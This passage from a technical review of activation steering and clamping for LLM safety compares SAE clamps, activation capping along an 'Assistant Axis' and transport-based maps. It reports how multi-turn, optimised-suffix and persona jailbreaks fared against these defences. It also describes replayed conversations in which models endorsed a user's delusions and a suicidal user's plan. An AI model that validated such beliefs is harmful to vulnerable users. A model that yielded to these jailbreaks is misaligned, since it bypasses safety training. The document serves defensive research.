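The clamp was far better than the system prompt at getting disguised harmful requests refused, but it had large side effects. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe requests by about 5 points, but it also increased over-refusal by 28 points and lowered the score on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, by 23 points. The system prompt kept the model's abilities almost intact, but it did worse than the clamp on XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

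In the multi-turn attacks, another model, GPT-4o, began with innocent questions and worked towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping the feature at 12 cut the success rate for malware instructions from 79.8 to 40.4 percent. Clamping it at 10 slightly raised the rate for one of the five topics, an article blaming pay gaps on women's choices, from 23.7 to 27.5 percent. The comparison with the system prompt is unreliable here because a second measurement with the same prompt gave an average attack success rate of 71.2 percent instead of 29.4. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

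The team found wrong answers but no refusals in the clamped model's benchmark responses, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Accuracy fell in every broad area of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose answer C far more often than before. Passing activations through the SAE without a clamp left MMLU at 66.5 percent and GSM8K at 85.7 percent, so the SAE itself did not cause the loss.

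To test whether refusal in particular had lowered accuracy, the researchers clamped feature 216, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy. Accuracy fell even further on some benchmarks. Asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model replied that the philosopher Alan Turing had created them. Since philosophy has no obvious connection with safety, the damage seems to come from holding a feature at a high value, whatever the feature represents.

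Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with a sudden drop in GSM8K accuracy. Clamping one of its refusal features to 1 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about 8 points, from 59.8 percent, with no measurable harm to arithmetic. Clamping it to 2.5 raised refusals to 80.0 percent but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9 to 60.7 percent. At 3, refusals rose only to 82.2 percent, while accuracy fell to 7.1 percent. The clamp value therefore needs careful tuning for each feature and model.

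The best evidence for a constant value comes from attacks that append a string of optimised nonsense to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that these strings work by suppressing refusal and that a clamp would restore it. They held feature 22373 and a second refusal feature, 20528, at only 5. The success rate of strings optimised on Phi-3 Mini itself fell from 53.8 to 8.0 percent, while the MMLU score fell by less than 5 points and the GSM8K score did not fall.

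But they had optimised the strings with the clamp switched off, so the attacker never had a chance to adapt to it. In another test, an attacking model rewrote its request after each failure. Against this attacker, clamping feature 22373 alone to 6 lowered the success rate only from 91.4 to 82.0 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent took a clamp of 12, which caused all the damage shown in the table. The two tests used different features and different attacks, but they give little reason to expect a mild clamp to stop a persistent attacker.

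### Forcing a feature on and switching it off

"Clamping" refers to two different edits. Phi-3 Mini's SAE allows 32 of its 24,576 features to be active at each token, so the average feature is active at about one token in 768 and is 0 at the rest. The table shows three rules applied at a token where a feature is inactive and at one where its value is 5.

| Rule | Edit where f = 0 | Edit where f = 5 |
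|---|---|---|
| Force on: always set to 12 | +12d | +7d |
| Switch off: always set to 0 | none | −5d |
| Conditional clamp: set to −300 if f is above 0 | none | −305d |

Forcing a rare feature on adds the same vector, 12d, to nearly every token. In practice this is additive steering with an exception for the few tokens where the feature was already active, so the objection that every token moves applies equally here. Switching a feature off is a much smaller intervention because it changes only the tokens where the feature is active, but it can't make the model refuse when it otherwise wouldn't.

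O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying feature 22373 by a constant, hoping to strengthen refusal only where the model already showed some. Multiplying by 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and did not change accuracy. Above a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell sharply, so the feature must be weakly active even on exam questions. Applying the clamp only to prompts that a separate classifier judged unsafe worked better. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and still raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 27.6 points. The constant clamp raised them by 37.7 points, and the difference came from unsafe prompts that the classifier failed to flag.

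### Clamping down only where a feature is active

Suppressing features suits unlearning, which aims to make a model unable to use dangerous knowledge. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma-2-2B that were often active on hazardous biology texts and almost never on safe ones. Farrell and colleagues had earlier set such features to a negative number whenever their activation rose above 0. Khoriaty and colleagues found that few features had an activation of exactly 0, so they raised the threshold slightly to keep faint activity from triggering the clamp.

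Setting five features to −300 when triggered lowered accuracy on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge from 58.6 to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 57.1 to 55.2 percent. RMU, a retraining method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions to 31.5 percent without reducing it on the harmless ones. The conditional clamp is therefore competitive with retraining, though not clearly better. The harmless questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the test could have missed damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, where damage is most likely.

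A second version set a separate refusal feature to −500 whenever any of ten hazardous features exceeded 0.05. It lowered accuracy further on both sets, to 27.2 and 53.5 percent. Despite the feature's name, this large negative value makes the model produce gibberish rather than a polite refusal, and the model kept doing so when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked this version with optimised strings. They concede that the attack was probably weak, because it also failed against RMU, and other researchers have broken established unlearning methods with more computing power.

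These values are also far outside the range the SAE can produce. ReLU never returns a negative number, so clamping a feature to −300 does much more than switch it off. The clamp is tolerable only because it is rarely triggered, and a harmless text that triggers it gets the full effect.

### Strength that fades

Another way to limit the damage is to push hard at the start of a reply and then let go. Xie added the decoder vector of a single feature to Gemma-2-2B and found that a constant push large enough to start step-by-step reasoning made the model write "Since" over and over. In the fading version, the strength at step t of the reply is

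α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, for example, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second, 22 at the third and below 1 by the ninth. Xie also rescaled each edited activation to its original length. Accuracy on GSM8K, scored by the last number in each answer, rose from 5.8 percent to 16.8 percent. Adding the word "Since" to the prompt gave 16.4 percent, so the steering did little more than supply a good first word. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 27.2 percent.

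A push that fades during the reply may be enough for refusal, because a model that begins by declining usually continues to decline. But an attacker might get the model to change course later in the reply, after the push has faded. Xie tested only mathematics and instructions about format and language, so his results don't show whether a fading push would withstand an attack.

### Suppressing harm and adding refusal together

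*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of edit. For each prompt, the unsteered model first writes up to 32 tokens of an answer, which the user never sees. The method then estimates which features contribute most to those tokens and sets the top 12 to zero throughout the real reply, to suppress harmful features that are active. It also adds fixed amounts of two refusal features during the reply's first eight tokens, rather than clamping them throughout.

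The test used 300 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as a film-maker asking how to pass cash through a crowdfunding campaign. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with little safety training, gave harmful answers to 90.3 percent of them. REINS lowered this to 26.3 percent and raised clear refusals from 3.7 to 63.7 percent. Its two parts, suppression and a push toward refusal, were each weaker alone. Suppression mostly produced harmless answers that weren't refusals, while the refusal push left many harmful answers in place. REINS was less effective on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B, where it lowered harmful answers from 82.0 to 51.7 percent.

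Ding and colleagues also report much weaker results for a baseline they credit to O'Brien and colleagues. However, the baseline sets features associated with harmful prompts to −1, whereas O'Brien and colleagues raised the value of a refusal feature. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original method would have performed.

Even this more selective edit did a lot of damage when applied to every prompt. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 50.0 to 45.4 percent, but the score for open-ended conversation fell from 7.25 out of 10 to 3.15. Most of the harm would therefore have been missed if the model had been evaluated only on multiple-choice tests. Refusals of safe requests with the same kind of disguise also rose, from 3.7 to 22.3 percent. The method takes about 18 seconds per prompt, including the search for features, whereas adding a vector takes almost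 no time.

A gate removed nearly all of these side effects. It compares the features active in a prompt with those typical of harmful prompts, and applies REINS only above a threshold. It opened for 99.3 percent of the harmful test prompts and 3.5 percent of the others. Harmful answers stayed at 26.7 percent, the conversation score recovered to 7.22 and refusals of safe requests fell back to 4.7 percent. The edit itself is no weaker, so when the gate opens by mistake, ordinary users get the model that scored 3.15.

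## The case for limiting a value only outside its normal range

REINS needed a separate detector to leave ordinary prompts unaffected, whereas a one-sided limit has a crude one built in. This is Anthropic's main argument for activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. Constantly pushing a model towards its usual character could reduce jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training), but it could also hurt the model's abilities. Anthropic describes capping as a "light-touch" alternative that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

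The argument starts from the view that training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful Assistant, but ties the model to it only loosely. Some conversations move the model towards other characters, some of which give harmful answers. If one direction in the model's activations tracks this movement, an operator can block the movement past a certain point and otherwise leave the activations unchanged.

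### From 275 roles to one axis

To find such a direction, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 replies per role. Different characters would answer the questions differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. For the default Assistant, the team collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

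They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies, separately for each role, and computed at every layer

axis = average for the default Assistant − average of the fully played roles

A high projection on this Assistant Axis means that the model is behaving like its usual self.

The team also checked whether the axis matches a real division among the characters, since subtracting any two averages gives a direction. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the first component ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between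 the first component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model. The biggest difference among the characters is therefore roughly how much each one resembles the Assistant.

Adding multiples of the axis to the activations also changed behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models give fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign them a villainous character. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

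### What moves a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues call movement towards the other end of the axis persona drift. To study it without jailbreaks, they had three frontier models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Each simulated user had a short biography and a topic. The tested models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range when helping with coding and writing. All three moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever frontier model played the user.

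The team found that the content of a user's message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it high. It fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or asked for a particular authorial voice.

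These numbers fit a model that responds mostly to the latest message, while the messages become more unusual, rather than the slow slide that "drift" suggests. The two explanations are hard to separate because what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. But if the latest message matters most, it is reasonable to use a limit based only on the current activation, which requires no record of earlier turns.

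Distance from the Assistant signals a higher risk of harmful answers but doesn't measure harm itself. In another experiment, Qwen was asked to play a role and answer an innocent question in the first turn, then to answer one of 440 harmful questions in the second. Across 2,750 such openings, and in the other models too, the projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Angels and demons were about equally far from it, so a limit on this axis restrains both, even though the demons gave more harmful answers.

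### The floor and its threshold

The update at each layer is

h ← h − v·min(v·h − t, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and t is the threshold. Suppose t is 3. For a token with a projection of 5, v·h − t is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. For a token with a projection of 1, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and the projection becomes exactly 3. A token at −20 also ends up at 3. This is the floor max(p, t) in another form, and it moves an activation no further than the threshold requires.

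A floor at a single layer has too little effect, so Lu and colleagues applied floors to blocks of adjacent layers at various depths, with a separate axis and threshold for each layer. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama. The best tradeoff between safety and capability came from layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

Lu and colleagues set the thresholds from 912,000 replies per model, which they had generated while mapping roles and character traits. They computed the projections of these replies and tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The choice matters because a stronger effect comes with more change to the model's behavior overall, as Meek and colleagues observe of their own limits on reward hacking. The 25th percentile gave the best tradeoff. Lu and colleagues note that the default Assistant's average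 reply lies at about the same point, so the floor keeps the model near the Assistant's typical value.

Lu and colleagues do not say which end of the axis they count the 25th percentile from, but counting from the high end, where the default Assistant lies, fits their other statements better. Counted that way, the floor would raise about three-quarters of the calibration replies, rather than the quarter it would raise under the usual count from the lowest value. Nearly all of those replies come from a model playing a character or showing an assigned trait, so the default Assistant's average should be well above the 25th percentile as usually counted. In an appendix, they also call a threshold at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, which is true of a floor only if the count starts from the high end.

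### Fewer harmful answers at little measured cost

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic's summary of the work gives a figure of roughly 50 percent.

Either figure is a relative reduction. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent reduction would leave success rates of about 26 to 35 percent. The same questions without a jailbreak produced harmful replies only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. The floor makes this kind of attack much less reliable, but an attacker who can try several personas would still often succeed.

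Capability held up well on four benchmarks with the floor active at every token. The team used 541 problems from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken "soft skills". Some settings slightly raised a few scores. O'Brien and colleagues got far worse results when they clamped a refusal feature hard enough to stop most unsafe requests, although the models and attacks were different.

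Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, then checked the settings on individual conversations. They did not keep the settings fixed and repeat the measurements on new questions, which Raj did do for additive steering, so the reported tradeoff may look somewhat better than it is.

The software used to run the models also affected the scores. A later experiment switched to a faster program and placed limits along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis. Scores were consistently 2 to 3 percent lower than with the original program, and limits along the component reduced harmful replies less than limits along the axis did. An operator with a different setup would therefore need to measure the effect on scores again rather than rely on the published results.

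The range of models is also narrow. All three are dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network, and none was a frontier model. Lu and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and no model that reasons at length before answering. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and recommend doing the same in the instructions published with their code. The code includes capping settings for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma.

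### Replayed conversations

The jailbreak test covers deliberate attacks. Lu and colleagues also examined harm that builds up over a conversation, by replaying a few long exchanges with the floor switched on and the user's messages unchanged.

In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were uncovering a new theory of AI minds. Qwen hedged at first but began to agree as its projection fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen called the user a pioneer who was not losing touch with reality. With the floor on, it answered the same messages with hedging and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, a distressed user grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea, but with the floor on, it recognised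 signs of serious distress and suggested that the user also seek out other people. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these were the best possible replies to someone at risk.

Because the user's messages are held fixed, a milder user can't explain the better replies. But the user wrote those messages in response to a model that was already drifting. A person who got a cautious answer on the third turn might have dropped the subject, or pressed harder and found a way round the caution. Lu and colleagues report that the replays still flowed reasonably well, but we can't tell from them how a live conversation would have gone.

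The team also chose these conversations because they had gone badly. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a second attempt would probably go somewhat better even without the floor. Replaying each conversation many times with and without the floor would show how much of the improvement it causes. For the delusion and suicide cases, the team reports contrasting transcripts rather than rates.

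Anyone can test the method with their own messages on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of language models, which hosts a demonstration that runs Llama with and without the floor. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced the demonstration in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, where they invite readers to attack the capped model and say that it is "not unbreakable of course".

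### How often the floor acts

A threshold near the Assistant's average is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that capping leaves most behaviour untouched because it intervenes only outside the normal range. If projections in ordinary replies follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, the floor raises half of them. The average change is then about 0.4 standard deviations, half of what a fixed clamp at the same value would cause. A floor two standard deviations below the average would raise only about 2 percent of projections.

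The calibration may also understate how often individual tokens fall below the floor. It appears to have used each reply's average projection over its tokens, but the floor applies to each token separately. Individual tokens vary more than averages, so a reply with a high average can still contain many tokens below the floor. A token also passes unchanged only if it is at or above the floor at all 8 or 16 layers. Some edits may be redundant, since raising the projection at one layer also raises it in the input to the next, but the share of tokens edited at one or more layers could still exceed one half.

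Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, provide a partial check on Qwen 3 32B. They averaged its activations over ordinary replies in each language and compared the projections of those averages with the published floor across layers 46 to 53. The English average lay above the floor, while the averages for the other 30 languages tested lay below it. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the floor leaves the default state in English unchanged. That is true of the average activation, but not necessarily of every token. If the projections are spread evenly around their average, the result suggests that fewer than half of English tokens need raising.

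Lu and colleagues don't report how often the floor acts in ordinary use, either where they present the method or in the appendices on its settings. They could measure this with almost no extra computation, because the rule already computes v·h − t for every token. The number of negative values in everyday conversations would show how often the floor acts, and their sizes how far it moves the activations. Until someone publishes such a count, the benchmark scores support only the claim that the edits do little damage on four kinds of task, however often they occur.

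### Role-play and fiction

People often want a model to play a character other than the Assistant. A novelist may need a convincing murderer, and a language student may want to practise with a rude waiter. The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, whether or not the character is dangerous, so a floor on it could make harmless characters blander too.

In one example, Lu and colleagues added the axis to Qwen's activations at every token and asked it, as a cyberbully, how to influence opinions of people's looks. It gave general advice about self-esteem and open communication, which is a good response to a jailbreak but useless to a novelist. Applying a floor seems milder than constant steering. In a replayed conversation where the user cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, the model with the floor still took on the role, but refused the unethical requests or suggested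 legal alternatives.

Limiting the value may do little harm to writing help in general. In the simulated conversations about writing, Qwen and Llama stayed close to the Assistant. Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. But these conversations included tasks such as tightening a magazine article, which are much less demanding than staying in character for an hour.

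Neither Lu and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues measured the quality of role-play or fiction with the floor on, and none of the four benchmarks covers it. Lu and colleagues could test it with the 50 roles they had already built to see how readily models take on a character when steered away from the Assistant. They could run these roles with the floor on, then have readers compare stories and dialogues without knowing which came from the capped model. They suggest similar side-by-side comparisons, judged by a language model, for other effects that are hard to score.

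If the limit turned out to make fiction much worse, an operator could lower the threshold for a fiction service. But the jailbreaks in the main test are requests to play a character, so a lower threshold would also make such attacks easier.

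## The case for reshaping the whole distribution

In October 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple proposed Activation Transport (AcT), which fits a map that gives activations from unwanted text roughly the same distribution as those from wanted text. The method is meant to move activations out of the unwanted range while keeping the differences between extreme tokens, which a cap or floor erases.

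They object that adding a constant moves a population's average but leaves its spread unchanged. Suppose, as before, that ordinary text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along some direction, and harmful text has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting 6 from the harmful text lines up the averages, but about 13 percent of harmful tokens are still more than 3 away from 0, compared with about 0.3 percent of ordinary tokens. Later layers then receive values that were rare in training, which can damage the text and weaken the control.

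The strength of a constant shift is also hard to set. Rodríguez and colleagues compared AcT with ITI-C, an earlier method that uses a linear classifier to choose the vector it adds. ITI-C's best multiplier was 8 for reducing toxicity in Gemma2-2B, 3 for the same task in Llama 3 8B, 2 for making either model more truthful, and about 5 for introducing a topic into Gemma's text. An operator would have to search again for every model and task.

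### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. If a heap of sand has to fill a hole of the same volume but a different shape, many plans would work, and the optimal one moves the grains least, usually measured by the squared distance each grain travels. For activations, the heap is the distribution from unwanted text and the hole is the distribution from wanted text, so the optimal edit changes the activations as little as it can while still matching the two.

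On a line, the best plan keeps the grains in order. Moving grains at 0 and 2 to 3 and 5 in order gives a total squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18, while swapping them gives 5² + 1² = 26. The optimal map therefore sends each percentile to the same percentile of the target, so the lowest value goes to the lowest and the median to the median.

For two bell curves, this gives a formula. A value's percentile depends only on how many standard deviations it lies from the mean, so the new value p′ must lie as many target standard deviations from the target mean as p lay from the source mean:

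(p′ − m₂)/σ₂ = (p − m₁)/σ₁

Solving for p′ gives the Gaussian map introduced earlier,

p′ = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(p − m₁)

where m₁ and σ₁ describe the unwanted text and m₂ and σ₂ the wanted text. Equal spreads reduce it to additive steering, as before. If the target has no spread at all, σ₂ is 0 and every token goes to m₂, which is a fixed clamp. A clamp is thus optimal only if the wanted text never varies.

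### How AcT fits its maps

Real activations don't follow bell curves exactly, so AcT fits a straight line to the data instead of using the formula. The developer runs the model on a few hundred toxic sentences and as many harmless ones, and averages each number in the activation, or unit, over the tokens of each sentence. For each unit, the developer sorts the toxic averages and the harmless averages, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and fits the line by least squares. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the sorted toxic and harmless values, with means m₁ and m₂, the slope is

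a = Σ(xᵢ − m₁)(yᵢ − m₂) / Σ(xᵢ − m₁)²

and the constant is m₂ − a·m₁. (The formula printed in the paper has the harmless values in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) The toxic and harmless sentences need not be about the same things, since the sorting does the pairing.

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time because each edit changes the input to later layers. After fitting the first layer's map, it runs the sentences again with that map switched on, fits the second layer's map to the resulting activations, and repeats this for each later layer. In Gemma2-2B, this left 0.56 percent of continuations toxic, compared with 0.65 percent when Rodríguez and colleagues fitted all layers at once. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

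The full set of maps for Gemma2-2B takes up less than a megabyte. If the strength is fixed, the developer can merge the maps into the model's weights so that they add no computation, but the operator can then no longer adjust them quickly.

AcT's strength setting, λ, has a natural stopping point at 1, where the unwanted population of activations has moved all the way to the wanted one. In tests that used AcT to introduce seven different topics into Gemma's writing, the effect peaked near λ = 1, where a median of 87 percent of sentences contained the topic. Beyond that, the topic appeared less often and the text quickly got worse. Mean-AcT, a version that only shifts the average, peaked at about 2.5. Because λ describes how far the activations have moved, an operator reducing toxicity still has to measure how much toxic text remains.

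### Toxicity results from 2024 and 2025

The 2024 tests used 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. In Gemma2-2B, the full linear map cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.56 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1 to 51.3 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the toxic share fell from 5.80 to 1.35 percent and MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3 to 64.5 percent.

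These models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with Mean-AcT still isolates what changing the spread adds. Mean-AcT left 0.54 percent of Gemma's continuations toxic and 1.38 percent of Llama's, with slightly smaller losses on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the linear map scored less than a point higher, with 26.0 percent against 25.1 in Gemma and 33.2 against 32.9 in Llama. Most of AcT's benefit on these tasks therefore came from moving the averages at many layers, which additive steering can also do.

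Fitting one layer at a time has another weakness: no map takes account of its effect on the layers above. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, kept AcT's straight-line maps but trained them all together. Their method, LinEAS, runs toxic sentences through the edited model and harmless ones through the original. At every layer it compares the sorted values of each unit, adds up all the squared differences, and adjusts every slope and constant at once to reduce the total. With only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences to learn from, it gave these results:

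| Model | Toxic, no edit | Toxic, AcT | Toxic, LinEAS | MMLU, no edit | MMLU, AcT | MMLU, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.07% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 0.73% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 48.3% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 1.88% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

LinEAS did clearly better than AcT on Gemma, and somewhat better or about the same elsewhere. But on Gemma it edited twice as many units as AcT, at different points in each layer, so joint training may not explain the whole gap. Much more toxicity remained on a harder set of prompts, where LinEAS lowered Qwen 7B's toxicity rate only from 25.2 to 15.4 percent.

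In these tests, Contrastive Activation Addition, the additive method described earlier, had almost no effect on toxicity when applied at the middle layer. Applied at every layer, it removed most of the toxicity but reduced Gemma's MMLU score to 26.9 percent, close to guessing. Mean-AcT also adds a constant at many layers but does not cause such damage, so Contrastive Activation Addition probably did so because it did not account for the edits already made at earlier layers.

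Joint training also lets the developer penalise each unit the edit touches. In Qwen 7B, editing about 1 percent of the units reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them and gave better perplexity and MMLU scores. Training took about nine minutes, compared with 16 seconds for AcT.

### Several clusters instead of one

AcT and LinEAS treat unwanted text as a single population, but toxic text includes insults, threats and slurs, which the model may represent in different places. A single shift can fail badly when there are several clusters. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with unwanted activations that lie between two clusters of wanted ones. The average of the wanted activations falls in the gap between the clusters, so a shift towards it moves activations to a region that contains neither cluster. If the wanted and unwanted activations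 have the same average, the shift is zero.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, propose a method, CHaRS, that moves different regions differently. It sorts the unwanted and the wanted activations into clusters. It then solves a small transport problem between the cluster centres, which determines how much of each unwanted cluster goes to each wanted one. Each unwanted cluster i gets a shift Dᵢ, from its own centre to the average of the centres it is sent to. While the model runs, each token receives a blend of these shifts:

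h′ = h + α·(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …)

The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for clusters closer to the token, and α is the strength. Within each cluster this is ordinary addition, because CHaRS assumes that paired clusters have the same spread. The team also tried giving each cluster its own spread and saw no improvement, possibly because they had too little data to estimate those spreads.

With maps at every layer, CHaRS left fewer toxic continuations than AcT's linear map: 0.53 against 0.67 percent in Gemma2-2B, 1.23 against 1.93 percent in Llama 3 8B, and 1.03 against 1.80 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU scores were lower with CHaRS than with AcT, by about a point in Gemma and 0.2 points in the other two models.

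### One vector or many

These results don't show how much the clusters contribute, because they don't include a comparison with the plain difference of averages. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) makes that comparison on Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B.

He first proved that the cluster shifts, averaged according to the clusters' sizes, always equal the single difference-of-averages vector. Suppose half of the toxic activations are at 4 and half at 10, while half of the harmless ones are at 0 and half at 2. The averages are 7 and 1, so the single shift is −6. If the plan sends 4 to 0 and 10 to 2, the shifts are −4 and −8. If it sends both clusters to 1, the middle of the harmless activations, the shifts are −3 and −9. Both pairs average −6 because any valid plan moves all of the toxic activations onto all of the harmless ones. Clustering can therefore make a difference only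 when a token's weights differ from the cluster sizes.

With its default settings, the published CHaRS code shifts every token by nearly the same vector. Its clusters group averages of whole texts, which lie close together and far from any single token, so a token is almost equally distant from all of them. At the layers Makarov examined, the average shift differed by no more than 2.7 percent from the single vector that Mean-AcT adds. He then ran the published code at every layer and compared it with Mean-AcT, also applied at every layer. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests, within preset margins of 10 percent for toxicity and 2 percent for perplexity.

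Makarov also built a version that varies the intervention by token. It groups individual tokens into 32 clusters and, for each token, gives most of the weight to the nearest clusters. He applied it to a single layer and counted how many of 3,000 continuations a classifier scored as more likely toxic than not. At a strength of three times the difference of averages, the count was 50 in Gemma and 128 in Granite with the single vector, compared with 26 and 30 with the clustered map. Average toxicity scores were 37 to 39 percent lower than with the single vector in Gemma and 51 to 61 percent lower in Granite, depending on the clustering's random starting point.

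Part of this gain may not come from treating tokens differently. A control map that used the same clusters but gave nearly every token the same shift also left about 30 percent less toxicity than the single vector. The selective map left less toxicity than this control in Granite, but the two did not differ significantly in Gemma, so a better single vector might achieve most of the gain there. The selective map's advantage also held under two other classifiers in Granite, but under only one of them in Gemma. Makarov chose his settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts, which may make the results look better than they would on new prompts.

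Steering this strongly raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23 to 37 percent with all of these maps, including the single vector. The clustered map also needs a plan that pairs each toxic cluster with a few nearby harmless ones. When Makarov used the default in the CHaRS code, which spreads each toxic cluster over nearly all the harmless ones, the text degenerated into repeated fragments.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

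Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the model's activations, so a map fitted on the original might not suit the quantized version. Makarov tested two common formats, INT8 and NF4, which use 8 and 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16.

INT8 compression changed very little. NF4 made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12 percent in Granite and 8 percent in Gemma, though the Gemma figure is less certain. An operator should therefore measure toxicity again after compressing a model, even without steering. Refitting maps on the NF4 models with CHaRS's default weighting changed the maps' average shift by 11 to 13 percent of its length, about as much as the single vector changed.

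Steering still worked in the compressed models. At strength 3, the selective map removed 88 to 92 percent of each model's toxicity and kept its advantage over the single vector. An operator may not need to refit the map for a compressed model. In the NF4 models, reusing the map fitted at full precision added no statistically clear toxicity, and the data rule out an increase of more than 14 percent of the toxicity that remains with the single vector.

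### Tokens from the wrong population

A map fitted to toxic text transforms every token as if it came from toxic text, which is why the map 0.5(p − 6) in the earlier example moved an ordinary token from 0 to −3. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which uses transport to update facts that a model has memorised, warns that mapping sentences from outside the source population could "lead to unpredictable results".

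Rodríguez and colleagues limit this by editing a unit only when its value lies between the lowest and highest values in the toxic calibration data. In their tests, dropping this restriction raised perplexity. But the restriction protects ordinary text only where its values fall outside the toxic range. With 500 calibration values from the harmful distribution above, that range would run from about 0 to 12. Roughly half of ordinary tokens lie above 0, so the map would still move them to around −3.

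SAKE instead applies the map only when a new prompt lies within a set distance of the centre of the prompts used to fit it. Scialanga and colleagues found that a larger limit catches more rewordings of the fact but also changes more unrelated answers.

The modest losses on MMLU suggest that models can tolerate considerable misplacement. Published tests may understate the damage, however, because they measure perplexity on Wikipedia, and the toxic and harmless comments used for fitting come from Wikipedia's discussion pages. With AcT and CHaRS at full strength, perplexity in those tests rose by 1.5 to 7.2 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Makarov ran the same methods on neutral text from another collection and found increases of 24 to 26 percent, but didn't test whether the choice of text caused the difference.

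### Units that vary together

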